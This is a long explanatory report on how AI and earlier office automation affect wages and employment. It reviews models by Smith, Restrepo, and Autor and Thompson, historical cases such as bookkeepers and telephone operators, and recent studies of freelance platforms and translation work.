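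The argument works only if AI faces a limit that people don't. Smith suggests computing power, which people don't need, and notes that chip factories get much more expensive with each generation. Energy and land are more worrying because people need them too. Horses also had a comparative advantage, in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed once motor vehicles made better use of the city land and human effort that horses required. In a 2026 introduction to the essay, Smith stressed that good jobs were possible rather than guaranteed, and called for laws to keep data centres from using too much energy and land.

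Critics reply that comparative advantage does not guarantee good pay. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people could keep an advantage in a few tasks and still earn a fraction of what they earn now. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that the principle relies on simplifying assumptions that no longer hold when AI is very powerful.

Smith's own numbers illustrate the disagreement. If five of the doctor's appointments are as good as one of the AI's, each of hers saves a fifth of the computing the AI would use for one appointment. When that computing is worth $2,000, her appointment saves $400, so she can charge the full $200 it is worth to the patient. If computing became so plentiful that the same amount cost $100, her appointment would save only $20, and she could not charge more than that, even though she would still have a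 comparative advantage in medicine.

Smith replies that computing will not become that cheap relative to what it can do, because a richer society will keep finding valuable uses for it. That may be true of chips, but the price of a given AI ability has fallen quickly, partly because developers have learned to get more out of each chip. These gains also reduce the computing saved when a doctor or a clerk does a task instead of AI.

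### When computing sets the wage

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion about the same world. It assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all useful work with a finite amount of computing, which is how it defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the supply of computing will keep growing without limit.

The argument starts from a distinction between bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, and supplementary work, which it can grow without. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while live entertainment probably isn't. If only people did a bottleneck task, it would hold back the rest of the economy as computing power grew, so firms would eventually use AI for it too. People and machines would therefore not simply specialise in different tasks, despite what a quick reading of comparative advantage suggests. People could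 still do bottleneck tasks alongside AI, and they might keep some supplementary work to themselves.

Once AI does every bottleneck task, a worker is worth the computing that she saves. If all work is a bottleneck, the economy's output is:

Y = A × (Q + H)

A worker's wage equals the output from one unit of computing multiplied by the number of units needed to replace her in the task that takes AI the most computing. Supplementary work that firms leave to people pays less than this, because otherwise firms would automate it.

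The wage stops rising with the economy, but it stays above zero because computing always has other uses. Suppose H is 100 units. When Q is also 100, workers receive half of all income. When Q reaches 9,900, the wage is the same, but workers receive 1 per cent of all income and the owners of the computing receive the rest.

Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. This only works if they have the land, energy and materials they had before, and an AI economy might outbid them. In *Discussion*, their published comments on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation. Today's workers already use a lot of it, so going from partial to full automation could still make them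 worse off. They also point out that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. Even if total wages don't fall, workers in a particular occupation could still earn less.

The premises are also open to question. Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing can replace athletes, because people watch sport to see other people struggle. Restrepo suggests that enough computing can make up for a missing human touch, as with an AI therapist that is always available and never tired. This disagreement hardly matters for invoice clerks, and Thompson and colleagues accept that most of Restrepo's results would hold even if AI could do only the work needed to keep the economy growing.

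They also question whether computing can keep growing so fast. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. Restrepo uses estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second, and a human brain the equivalent of at least 10^16. Eight billion brains would therefore have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the world's computers. If replacing people took as much computing as their brains use, labour's share of income would not approach zero for a long time.

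But replacing a clerk may take much less computing. Restrepo assumes that the computing needed for each task eventually stops falling, and the wage depends heavily on where it stops. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have. If such gains continue, the computing needed to do a clerk's work will keep shrinking, and so will the most an employer would pay her.

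In Restrepo's model, how wages change during the transition depends on what limits automation. If the limit is a shortage of computing, wages change gradually and workers have time to move between tasks. If the limit is what AI can do, firms automate each task as soon as it becomes possible, and wages can change suddenly. Office work looks closer to the second case, because computing is already a small part of the cost of a task like checking an invoice. As AI takes over their tasks, workers can move to the ones it can't yet do, and their pay may rise because those skills are scarce. Once AI can do the last of these tasks, pay drops to the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, so stable pay in an office job today is weak evidence that it will last.

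## Why did computerisation cut the number of bookkeepers but raise their pay?

When a job is partly automated, the pay of the people who still do it can rise or fall, and theory alone does not predict which. Each outcome has happened to a different kind of clerk in the United States.

| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million (−32%) | $13.07 | $18.17 (+39%) |
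| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million (+175%) | $14.30 | $12.43 (−13%) |

In 1980 inventory clerks earned about 9 per cent more than bookkeepers, but by 2018 bookkeepers earned 46 per cent more than inventory clerks. Yet computers took over routine tasks in both jobs. Inventory clerks used to check stock against specifications, compile inventories and compute prices, tasks about as easy to program as adding up a ledger. Autor and Thompson, who estimated these figures, point out that the usual theories of automation would have predicted much the same outcome for both groups.

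### The hardest task decides who can do the job

Autor and Thompson's explanation depends on which tasks computers left for people. They define expertise as the ability to do tasks that most people could not do without training, and it earns higher pay because it is scarce. Greeting customers or packing light boxes requires no expertise. Workers can do tasks that require less expertise than they have, but not tasks that require more.

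The model also assumes that a worker has to do every task in her job that a machine does not do. A firm could in principle give each task to the cheapest person able to do it, but splitting up a job is often impractical. Professionals usually file their own travel claims, for example, because only the traveller knows why she spent the money. Only people who can do the hardest remaining task can therefore take the job.

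Suppose a town has 1,000 workers whose expertise is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A clerk there opens the post, which takes no expertise, enters figures, which takes 20, and reconciles accounts, which takes 60. Only the 400 people above 60 can do the job. If software takes over the data entry, the same 400 people qualify, and each has more time for reconciling accounts. If software takes over the reconciling instead, 800 people qualify. The newcomers compete with the existing clerks, so pay can fall even though each clerk gets more done.

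The gain in output comes from the time that automation frees. In the model, a worker divides her day evenly among her remaining tasks, and each task counts equally towards the result. If machines take over four of ten tasks, she can spend a sixth of her day on each of the other six instead of a tenth. Even if the machines do no more of their four tasks than she used to do, her output is multiplied by:

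(10/6)^(6/10) ≈ 1.36

Autor and Thompson assume that the elasticity of demand is above 1, so customers buy enough of the extra output for the worker's pay to rise. Her pay keeps rising as machines become able to do more of her easier tasks. When they can do the hardest one, it drops immediately to the level of jobs that anybody can do.

On this account, accounting software took over the clerks' filing and basic arithmetic and left them with complicated reconciliations and problem-solving. Inventory clerks once needed significant training to track and price goods, but scanners and inventory systems took over that work and left them counting stock and filling shelves. The same task can be expert work in one job but not in another. *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson's essay applying the model to AI, gives the example of proofreading, which is a minor chore for a professor but a core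 skill for an editorial assistant.

Taxi drivers and proofreaders followed the same two paths as the clerks. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson said that satellite navigation made drivers' knowledge of local streets much less valuable. According to Autor and Thompson's 2026 lecture slides, there were about three and a half times as many taxi drivers and chauffeurs in 2018 as in 1980, and their pay had grown by 16 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in other occupations. Navigation was not the only cause, because ride-hailing apps also arrived during those years. The number of proofreaders fell by 60 per cent and their pay rose by 44 per cent. They no longer had to lay the proof and the original side by side on a reading board, but they still had to find and correct the errors.

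### Measuring expertise by counting rare words

To test the model, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that did not depend on pay. They observed that specialists invent words for things they discuss often. Economists say "elasticity" to avoid a longer explanation, while most other people rarely need the word. An expert word is both rare and concentrated in a few subjects. "Pernicious" is rare, but novelists, lawyers and doctors all use it, so it reveals little about the writer's field.

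They took word counts from a 1995 guide for teachers, based on 60,000 samples of text, and in effect scored each word as follows:

score = 100 − 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

U is how often the word occurs per million words, reduced if it occurs in only a few subjects. A word that scores ten points higher is ten times rarer. "Luminance" scores 69.5 and "color" scores 39, so "luminance" is about a thousand times rarer. A task's score is the average score of the words in its description, and an occupation's score is the average score of its tasks.

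The method has obvious weaknesses. Simple words such as "mop" can be rare in print, so Autor and Thompson had to adjust the scores with a list of 3,000 words that nine-year-olds know. A physicist's task of devising procedures for testing materials still scores low because all the words are common. Operating "punchcard tabulating machines, such as sorters and collators" has one of the highest scores they quote, probably because words like "collators" are rare in print. Among managers, higher scores go with lower pay, which Autor and Thompson attribute to vague job descriptions.

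Across all 303 occupations in the study, though, the scores predict pay well. An occupation that scored one standard deviation higher paid roughly 16 per cent more in 1980 and 31 per cent more in 2018. Autor and Thompson write in their essay that these are the gaps left after allowing for education, but the original study's estimates that allow for education are smaller, at about 14 and 17 per cent.

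Autor and Thompson then worked out how each job had changed by comparing the US government's task descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018. The two lists use different wording, so they used a language model to convert each description into 1,536 numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match in 1977. They set the cut-off for a close match after checking 600 proposed matches by hand. The method sometimes counts similar work as both removed and added. For file clerks, it treats entering data with a keypunch as a removed task and entering data into a computer as a new one, although the clerk is typing in data either way.

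### Pay and employment moved in opposite directions

Between 1980 and 2018, a rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise was associated with a pay rise of about 18 per cent, after allowing for the broad type of occupation and the number of tasks it gained or lost. Few occupations changed that much. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with a fall of about 5 per cent in employment.

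The number of tasks had a different effect. Occupations that gained 10 per cent more tasks had about 3 per cent higher pay and 14 per cent more employment. Autor and Thompson conclude that extra tasks raise the demand for workers, while a need for more expertise reduces the number of people who qualify. Exposure scores count the tasks that AI can do, so they leave out the effect of changes in expertise.

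Pay rose both where occupations lost easy tasks and where they gained hard ones. The evidence on employment comes mainly from the tasks that disappeared, and the estimate for new tasks is too imprecise to show whether they had an effect. Changes in expertise alone accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation in how occupations' pay changed, and about 2 per cent of the variation in how their employment changed. Many other things influence both, so expertise is a poor basis for forecasting what will happen to a particular job.

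These are correlations, and something else might have changed both an occupation's tasks and its pay, so Autor and Thompson ran a second test based on routine tasks, which computers were most likely to take over. They had GPT-4.1 classify tasks as routine or not, and agreed with 89 of the 100 answers they checked. Routine tasks fell from half of all tasks in 1977 to less than a third in 2018. For each occupation, Autor and Thompson calculated how much the average expertise would change if all its 1977 routine tasks disappeared. Because this prediction uses only the 1977 list, later events in the occupation could not have influenced it.

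In 1980, accounting clerks and payroll clerks earned similar pay, at the 28th and 33rd percentiles. Removing their routine tasks was predicted to raise the accounting clerks' expertise by about two standard deviations and lower the payroll clerks' by about the same amount. Each standard deviation of predicted gain went with about 5 per cent higher pay, so the estimates imply that pay in the two jobs should have diverged by more than 20 per cent.

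The employment result is weaker. Across all 300 occupations in this test, predicted expertise had no detectable effect on employment. A clear negative effect appears only after excluding four occupations whose employment collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators and two groups of factory machine operators. Autor and Thompson argue that these do not fit the model, which assumes that every job contains some tasks machines cannot do. That is a fair reason to treat them separately, but it limits the result to jobs that survived, so an office worker worried about AI cannot use it to judge whether her own job will survive.

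### Fewer qualified clerks, or less work for them?

The model explains the rise in bookkeepers' pay better than the fall in their number. In the town example, 400 people can still do the clerk's job after software takes over data entry. The formal model also holds employment in such a job constant, so the job shrinks only relative to jobs that have become easier to enter. But the United States lost half a million bookkeeping jobs while employment in other occupations grew by 49 per cent.

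Computerisation could have shut people out of bookkeeping if it made the hardest part of the job harder, for instance by requiring clerks to learn complicated software. We can't tell from Autor and Thompson's data whether this happened, because they measure the average expertise of an occupation's tasks, not the expertise needed for the hardest one.

Another possible explanation, which the paper gives only in a footnote, is that computers made clerks so productive that they met all the demand for their work, much as Americans eventually had enough cotton cloth. This seems likely for bookkeeping, because a firm needs its books kept only once.

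A fall in demand would normally lower pay, but average pay in an occupation also depends on who stays. Suppose an office has five clerks earning $10 an hour and five earning $16, an average of $13. If four of the lower-paid clerks leave, the average rises to $15, although nobody has had a raise. Autor and Thompson tried to separate this effect from a rise in pay for the same kind of worker. They found signs of both but could not estimate either precisely.

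The most plausible account combines the two explanations. Computers took the easier tasks, so firms needed fewer clerks and kept the ones who could do the harder work. The model better explains what happened to inventory clerks. Online shopping created a lot of warehouse work, but higher demand alone should have raised their pay. Their pay fell, so the job probably did become easier to enter.

### What happened to the people who lost the work

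Average pay in an occupation excludes people who have left it. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) instead compared groups of workers, and their results are much less encouraging. They attribute 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to relative pay losses among groups that specialised in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries.

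The two studies are compatible. If a bookkeeper lost her job in 1990 and became a cashier, her lower pay reduces her group's average in Acemoglu and Restrepo's data, while the average for the remaining bookkeepers may rise. The 50 to 70 per cent is a share of the changes in relative pay, so it does not mean automation cut most people's wages.

The best evidence on individual workers comes from an older office technology, the mechanical telephone switch. In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, which ran most of the US network, installed mechanical switches in exchanges serving over half of the network, and callers began to dial numbers themselves.

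AT&T switched to dial telephones one city at a time, and similar cities often switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, got them in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares how outcomes changed in an affected group and a less affected one over the same period. They collected the switch dates from company archives and thousands of newspaper articles, and linked them to census records for about 2,800 smaller cities.

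After a city changed over, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. About 2 per cent of young, white, American-born women with jobs had been operators. Because turnover was high, the change may have closed off a first job to as many as 10 to 15 per cent of the women in some age groups.

Feigenbaum and Gross tracked what happened to existing operators, using family trees from a genealogy website to follow women whose names changed when they married. They compared each operator with similar working women from the same neighbourhood. In cities that kept manual exchanges, operators were about 25 percentage points more likely than these women to be working as telephone operators ten years later. In cities that changed over, the gap was about 9 points smaller. For operators aged 26 or over, who were more likely to have made a career of it, the gap was about 40 points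 in cities that kept manual exchanges and 14 points smaller in cities that changed over. Operators in cities that changed over were also less likely to be working at all, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

A government survey from the time found that, of 78 operators who lost their jobs in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later. Another 33 had found work elsewhere, mostly in shops, offices and private switchboards, and 27 had done neither. Many of those surveyed had been unemployed for a while, and many earned less than before.

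Younger women who had not yet started work did much better. Their employment rate did not fall, because more of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as employers finding new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. They found no sign that local pay fell, though the wage data are limited. Recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places that the Great Depression had hit hard.

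This is encouraging for people who have not yet chosen an occupation. But young women could become typists because nobody was automating typing then, whereas AI affects similar office jobs at the same time.

Firms can also be slow to automate a task that is easy to describe. AT&T took nearly a century to replace its telephone operators. In a separate study, Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to AT&T's need to adapt its whole system first, because almost everything else the company did depended on how operators switched calls.

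Bank tellers fared differently from telephone operators, although their jobs looked equally easy to automate. Autor and Thompson had to leave tellers out of the second test because every task on their 1977 list was routine, and removing the routine tasks would have left nothing to score. Banks still employed tellers decades after cash machines became common. The usual explanation, associated with the economist James Bessen, is that cash machines let a bank run a branch with fewer tellers, so banks opened more branches. Tellers also kept the work that cash machines could not do.

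### Two office jobs today

Applying the model to AI means asking which of a job's tasks AI removes and whether they are the expert ones. The answer can depend on how an employer uses AI. The table gives two possibilities each for accounts-payable clerks and customer service representatives.

| Job | What AI takes over | What people still do | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts-payable clerk | Reading invoices and matching them to orders | Tracing mismatches, settling disputes | Higher pay, fewer clerks |
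| Accounts-payable clerk | Tracing mismatches and settling disputes as well | Phoning suppliers, chasing approvals | Lower pay, easier entry |
| Customer service representative | Simple enquiries, through a chatbot | Complaints and unusual cases | Higher pay, fewer representatives |
| Customer service representative | Working out the answer, which appears on the representative's screen | Talking to the customer | Lower pay, easier entry |

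An AI agent that can trace mismatches moves the accounts-payable clerk's job from the first row towards the second, because tracing them is one of the clerk's most expert tasks. Clerks' pay may be protected if they still decide when to give way to a supplier in a dispute, because that skill is hard to replace. If the firm instead hands disputes to the manager who placed the order, the clerk's job would need little training. The model would then predict more clerks, but if demand for their work hardly grows, they could end up with both lower pay and fewer jobs.

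Customer service shows more clearly that employers can choose how to use the technology. A chatbot that answers the easy questions leaves people with the hard ones, and fewer applicants can handle a day of only difficult calls. A program that suggests answers to representatives makes the job easier to enter, because newcomers no longer need to know the products and policies by heart. Autor and Thompson cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found such a tool substantially improved junior staff's performance, mainly by helping them learn faster. On the model's logic, easier entry should eventually reduce the extra pay that experienced staff earn.

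Either arrangement may be temporary. In chess, teams of people and computers could briefly beat both human players and computers playing alone, until computers improved so much that the human partner added nothing. Autor and Thompson think customer service may be going the same way. If AI can also handle the difficult calls, the job becomes more like the telephone operator's than the bookkeeper's.

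Thompson told MIT Sloan that when a job employs fewer people at higher pay, a company can usually manage the change by not replacing people who leave. Falling pay is harder to manage, because it damages morale and makes staff more difficult to recruit and keep.

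## Has AI changed prices and hiring in freelance and contract work?

Freelancers sell their work one job at a time, many of them through online platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr. Clients either post a job, such as writing ten product descriptions, for freelancers to bid on, or search profiles and invite a freelancer directly. *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* (Stephany, 2026) cites estimates that between 154 million and 435 million people worldwide did online gig work in 2023.

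If AI is pushing down the price of office work, freelancers should notice before employees do. Their contracts are short, so they often agree on new prices with clients, and rates can fall without anyone taking a pay cut in an existing job. A client who decides that ChatGPT can write the product descriptions can stop posting jobs without dismissing anyone. If she still wants a person, she can compare freelancers' rates and switch to a cheaper one at once. An employer who wants to save money has to consider notice periods, morale and the employee's other work.

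### Does price now count for more than skill?

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) is the most direct test of price competition. It asks whether AI has commoditised freelance work, meaning that clients treat freelancers as interchangeable and choose mainly on price. Several experiments have found that AI helps weaker workers more than stronger ones. If a beginner with ChatGPT can write nearly as well as an experienced copywriter, a client has less reason to pay for experience.

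Siddiq and Zhang collected every searchable Upwork profile in March 2026 and kept the 49,610 freelancers who had won at least one contract in 2022 and listed a field of work. These freelancers won 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. The researchers divided the information that clients see into four groups:

- **Self-presentation:** the freelancer's title, description and skill tags.
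- **Credentials:** education, past employment and portfolio.
- **Reputation:** earlier contracts, ratings, written feedback and badges.
- **Price:** the posted hourly rate.

The researchers used a language model to turn the text into numbers. For each quarter, they fitted an equation that predicted how many contracts each freelancer would win. They fitted it once for each of the 16 possible combinations of the four groups of variables. A group's contribution was the average change in the prediction when they added that group. For example, if adding the hourly rate raised a freelancer's predicted contracts by 4 per cent on average, price contributed 4 per cent.

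Finally, they used difference-in-differences to compare how the contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in fields more and less exposed to AI. They measured exposure with the strict version of the Eloundou score, which counts only tasks that a language model can speed up without extra software. Translation scored highest, at 0.8, and audio production scored zero. The table shows the estimated changes for the most exposed field compared with an unexposed one.

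| | All quarters since ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of the three skill signals together | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of the posted rate | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Lead of freelancers with strong skill signals over those with weak ones | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Lead of higher-priced freelancers over lower-priced ones | −3.2% | −7.9% |

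All the changes grew over time, as one would expect if clients gradually learned to use better models. But the second and third rows are weaker evidence than they look. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the four contributions have to add up to the fall in contracts, and they regard the way the fall divides among them as the finding. However, a profile also reveals a freelancer's trade. If clients simply bought fewer translations, the word "translator" would predict fewer contracts than before, and this would appear in the equation as a fall in the value of profile text, even if clients still cared just as much about finding a good translator.

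The last two rows avoid most of this problem because they compare stronger with weaker freelancers and more expensive with cheaper ones. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with strong skill signals won more contracts, and so did those with higher rates. Both advantages shrank more in exposed fields. Work moved towards cheap freelancers, which also helps to rule out the possibility that clients focused more on price because they took a high rate as a sign of quality.

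The shift could still be partly chance. Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores among the 102 fields 2,000 times and repeated the analysis. For the whole period since ChatGPT, 35 per cent of shuffles produced a change in the skill lead at least as large as the real one, and 41 per cent did so for the price lead. For the last four quarters, the figures were 17 and 12 per cent. Both changes appeared together in only 4.4 per cent of shuffles for the whole period and 0.5 per cent for the last four quarters. The evidence for commoditisation is therefore fairly good for 2025 and early 2026 and weak before that.

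The study also lacks data on freelancers who had closed their accounts by March 2026, and these freelancers may have lost the most work. Siddiq and Zhang had each freelancer's posted rate only for March 2026. They argue that this matters little, because the hourly rates a freelancer earned varied by about $8 over the period, while posted rates varied by about $46 from one freelancer to another. They also could not follow individual clients, so they cannot tell whether clients became more price-conscious or those who cared most about quality left.

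The average price of freelance work can fall even if no freelancer lowers her rate. Suppose clients buy ten articles a month, five from writers who charge $50 and five from writers who charge $20. If one order moves from a $50 writer to a $20 writer, the average price falls from $35 to $32. The UCLA results suggest that orders have moved in this way, but they can't show whether any freelancer has cut her rate.

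### Fewer jobs, especially short ones

Three earlier studies measured how the amount of work changed in the months after ChatGPT's release. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, analysed almost 1.4 million job posts on a large platform from July 2021 to July 2023. They grouped posts by the skills clients asked for, then compared writing, software and engineering jobs, which they called automation-prone, with jobs they considered manual. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for automation-prone jobs had fallen by 21 per cent relative to manual ones. Posts for writing fell by 30 per cent, software and web development by 21 per cent and engineering by 10 per cent. After image generators came out, posts for graphic design fell by 18 per cent and 3D modelling by 16 per cent.

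The falls were larger in fields where more people searched Google for ChatGPT together with the name of the work, such as "ChatGPT writing". This supports the idea that clients were replacing freelancers with AI rather than cutting back for unrelated reasons.

However, the "manual" group consisted of audio work, video work and data entry, and data entry is among the most exposed office jobs on most recent lists. Demirci and colleagues included it because it scores low on the Felten index. Their averages imply that the typical weekly number of data-entry posts fell by about a fifth after ChatGPT, compared with about 7 per cent for audio and video. AI may also have caused some of the fall in data entry, in which case the 21 per cent estimate for the other jobs is too low.

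Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in writing, proofreading and copy-editing got 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 per cent less than freelancers in less affected occupations. The results for designers were almost identical after image generators came out several months earlier, so a general slump in writing work at the end of 2022 can't explain both.

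The 2 per cent figure probably understates the loss. Writers became 1.2 percentage points less likely to find any job in a given month, a drop of about a tenth, and those who did find work got 4.7 per cent fewer jobs, which together imply about 14 per cent fewer jobs. The 2 per cent comes from a formula similar to a logarithm, which Hui and his co-authors used because their data included many months with no jobs and zero has no logarithm. Its results don't translate well into percentages when most of the numbers are zero. Siddiq and Zhang's 7 per cent has the same problem. For a freelancer who would have won two contracts in a quarter, it means about 10 per cent fewer contracts.

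Hui and colleagues also found that good freelancers were no safer. They used several measures of quality, including past earnings, success rate, hourly rate and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. No measure showed better freelancers clearly losing less, and some appeared to show them losing more. Hui and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped weaker competitors catch up, and that the best freelancers kept charging high prices after a cheap substitute arrived. Both explanations fit the later UCLA results, though the two studies use data from the same platform.

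The third study separates the jobs that lost work from those that gained it. In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 3 million posts from an unnamed leading platform into 116 groups of skills. They checked every group by hand and used GPT-4o to help label them. They called 12 groups substitutable, because a non-expert with a language model could do the work about as well as an expert. They called another 59 complementary, because a model could halve an expert's time but a non-expert still could not do the job. They classed the remaining 45 as unaffected.

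Posts for substitutable work fell by 24 per cent relative to unaffected work, but much of this gap came from growth in unaffected work. After ChatGPT's release, unaffected posts rose by 17 per cent and substitutable posts fell by about 11 per cent. Teutloff and colleagues put the fall in substitutable posts at only 7 per cent because they subtract one percentage from another. The fall was concentrated in jobs that clients expected to last three weeks or less. For longer projects, the estimates were smaller and could be due to chance.

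Changes in demand varied widely by type of work. Posts for writing "About us" pages fell by 59 per cent, real-estate writing by 52 per cent and blog writing by 20 per cent, while posts for fiction writing and editing did not fall significantly. Demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled, and demand for machine-learning work rose by about a quarter. Demand for complementary work as a whole changed little, but posts for novices in that group fell by about 15 per cent relative to unaffected work. Teutloff and colleagues warn that estimates for single groups are less reliable than the averages, because some groups were already growing or shrinking before ChatGPT.

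### Lower rates or less work?

A freelancer who works 100 hours a month at $30 an hour earns $3,000. If clients give her 20 per cent less work, she earns $2,400 and has 20 hours free to look for other work. If they cut her rate to $24 instead, she also earns $2,400 but still works 100 hours. Earnings alone don't show which has happened, so researchers need to look at prices separately.

Price cuts seem likely because freelancers now compete for fewer jobs. Teutloff and colleagues found that applicants per post for substitutable work rose by about 22 per cent, almost entirely because there were fewer posts. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, also found that the number of jobs fell by more than the number of freelancers bidding for them. Competition increased most in programming, because ChatGPT helped freelancers from other fields to write code. They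 had a good reason to move, since programming jobs on the platform paid $345 on average and other jobs $239. Freelancers with the best ratings and earnings moved the most.

Even so, the early studies contain little evidence that prices fell:

| Study | Amount of exposed work | Price of exposed work |
|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | 21% fewer posts | Budgets on the remaining posts rose by about 6% |
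| Hui and colleagues | 2% fewer jobs a month on the headline measure | Earnings per job roughly unchanged |
| Teutloff and colleagues | 24% fewer posts | Budgets fell by about 12%, but this could be chance |
| Siddiq and Zhang | 7% fewer contracts | Work moved towards cheaper freelancers; changes in rates unknown |

The first row uses figures from The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, which also reports that bids per post rose by 8.6 per cent and the number of skills clients asked for rose by 2.2 per cent. The published version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* concludes that the remaining jobs are more complex and better paid. That doesn't mean clients pay more for the same work, because the average budget also rises if they stop posting $50 jobs and keep posting $500 ones. Bookkeepers' average pay can rise in the same way when the lowest-paid ones leave.

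In months when they had work, freelancers in Hui and colleagues' study got 4.7 per cent fewer jobs and earned 5.1 per cent less. This is the study's best clue about prices, and it suggests that earnings per job barely changed, although the income figure is imprecise. Teutloff and colleagues interpret their budget figures as showing no change, but their estimate is a fairly large fall, with a margin of error that only just includes zero. Their results may differ from Demirci's because their substitutable groups were mostly writing and translation, whereas about three-quarters of the automation-prone posts in Demirci's study were for software. Budgets are also only what clients say they will pay before they have seen any bids.

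This evidence suggests that freelancers in exposed fields lost work in the first year after ChatGPT's release, but it isn't clear whether they also had to accept lower rates. They may have avoided cutting their rates because a freelancer's posted rate applies to all her clients, so lowering it to win one job could reduce her pay on others.

Some freelancers earned less because they took smaller jobs. Yiu, Seamans and Raj studied 312,143 freelancers on a large platform, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that total contracts and earnings there held steady after ChatGPT. This is compatible with the other studies, which compare exposed fields with less exposed ones. But established freelancers submitted 51 to 62 per cent fewer bids, while new ones joined. In software and data work, where many more people began to bid, established freelancers made a smaller share of their bids on jobs worth over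 $1,000 and a larger share on small jobs. Highly skilled freelancers made this shift more than others.

Freelance jobs that involve generative AI had a median minimum budget 1.42 times that of other jobs and attracted 1.88 times as many bids, according to *The Invisible Hand* (2025). Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports the same split in Upwork's own data, with AI replacing simple, repetitive work and creating demand for AI-related jobs. Upwork has an interest in telling freelancers that they can earn more by learning AI. The higher budgets don't establish this, because a client who wants a chatbot is buying a larger and more technical project than one who wants a blog post.

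### What firms spend on AI instead

Studies of freelance platforms can't show what clients did after they stopped hiring there. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payments that thousands of firms made through Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works. All of the firms had paid freelance platforms in each of the first two quarters of 2022. The share of their spending that went to those platforms fell from 0.66 per cent in late 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. More than half of the firms spent nothing on freelance platforms in the second quarter of 2025.

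Stevens tested whether AI spending replaced freelance spending by comparing firms that relied heavily on freelance platforms before ChatGPT with firms that used them little. The heaviest users cut the share of their spending that went to platforms by 15 percentage points more than the lightest users did, and raised the share that went to AI by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that the heaviest users spent an extra $0.03 on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance spending. The estimate for the next-heaviest users was $0.30, and Stevens thinks the true figure is probably between the two.

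The two changes for the heaviest users imply about 5 cents rather than 3. The saving is much smaller than it appears, because it leaves out the time that the firm's own staff spend writing prompts, checking results and building systems. In the earlier invoice example, computing cost 6 cents for every dollar of work done by hand, but the full cost of accepted work was 46 cents.

It is also uncertain how much of the cut in freelance spending AI caused. Firms hire freelancers on and off, so some of the heaviest users in early 2022 must have had an unusually large project, and their spending would have fallen afterwards even without AI. Stevens notes that these firms already spent significantly more in late 2021, before ChatGPT, but argues that the later drop was much larger and lasted. AI spending also rose by more than five times as much as platform spending fell, so most of the increase must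 have paid for something other than replacing freelancers. The data show that these firms moved money from freelance platforms to AI, but not that AI did the freelancers' jobs.

### Translators and outsourced call centres

Translators faced competition from machines long before ChatGPT, so they are a good test of the long-term effects of such competition. Hui and colleagues cite research showing that the introduction of Google's machine translation reduced translators' employment, and Demirci and colleagues left translation out of their main analysis because such tools had already affected it.

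ChatGPT seems to have reduced translation work further. Teutloff and colleagues found that job posts for translation between Western European languages fell by 23 per cent relative to unaffected work. The falls were smaller for languages that language models handled less well, such as Arabic and Hebrew. Posts for Spanish localisation, which means adapting a text to local readers as well as translating it, did not fall significantly.

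There is some evidence that translators' rates fell too. In a 2023 study by Qiao and co-authors, cited by Teutloff and colleagues, translators got fewer jobs and lower pay after ChatGPT's release, while web developers may have earned more. This is the clearest case in the platform research of both work and pay falling, but it covers only the first months. Rates may also be hard to compare over time, because some translators now correct a machine's draft instead of starting from the original text. If a client pays half as much per word for this and it takes half as long, the translator's hourly pay has not changed.

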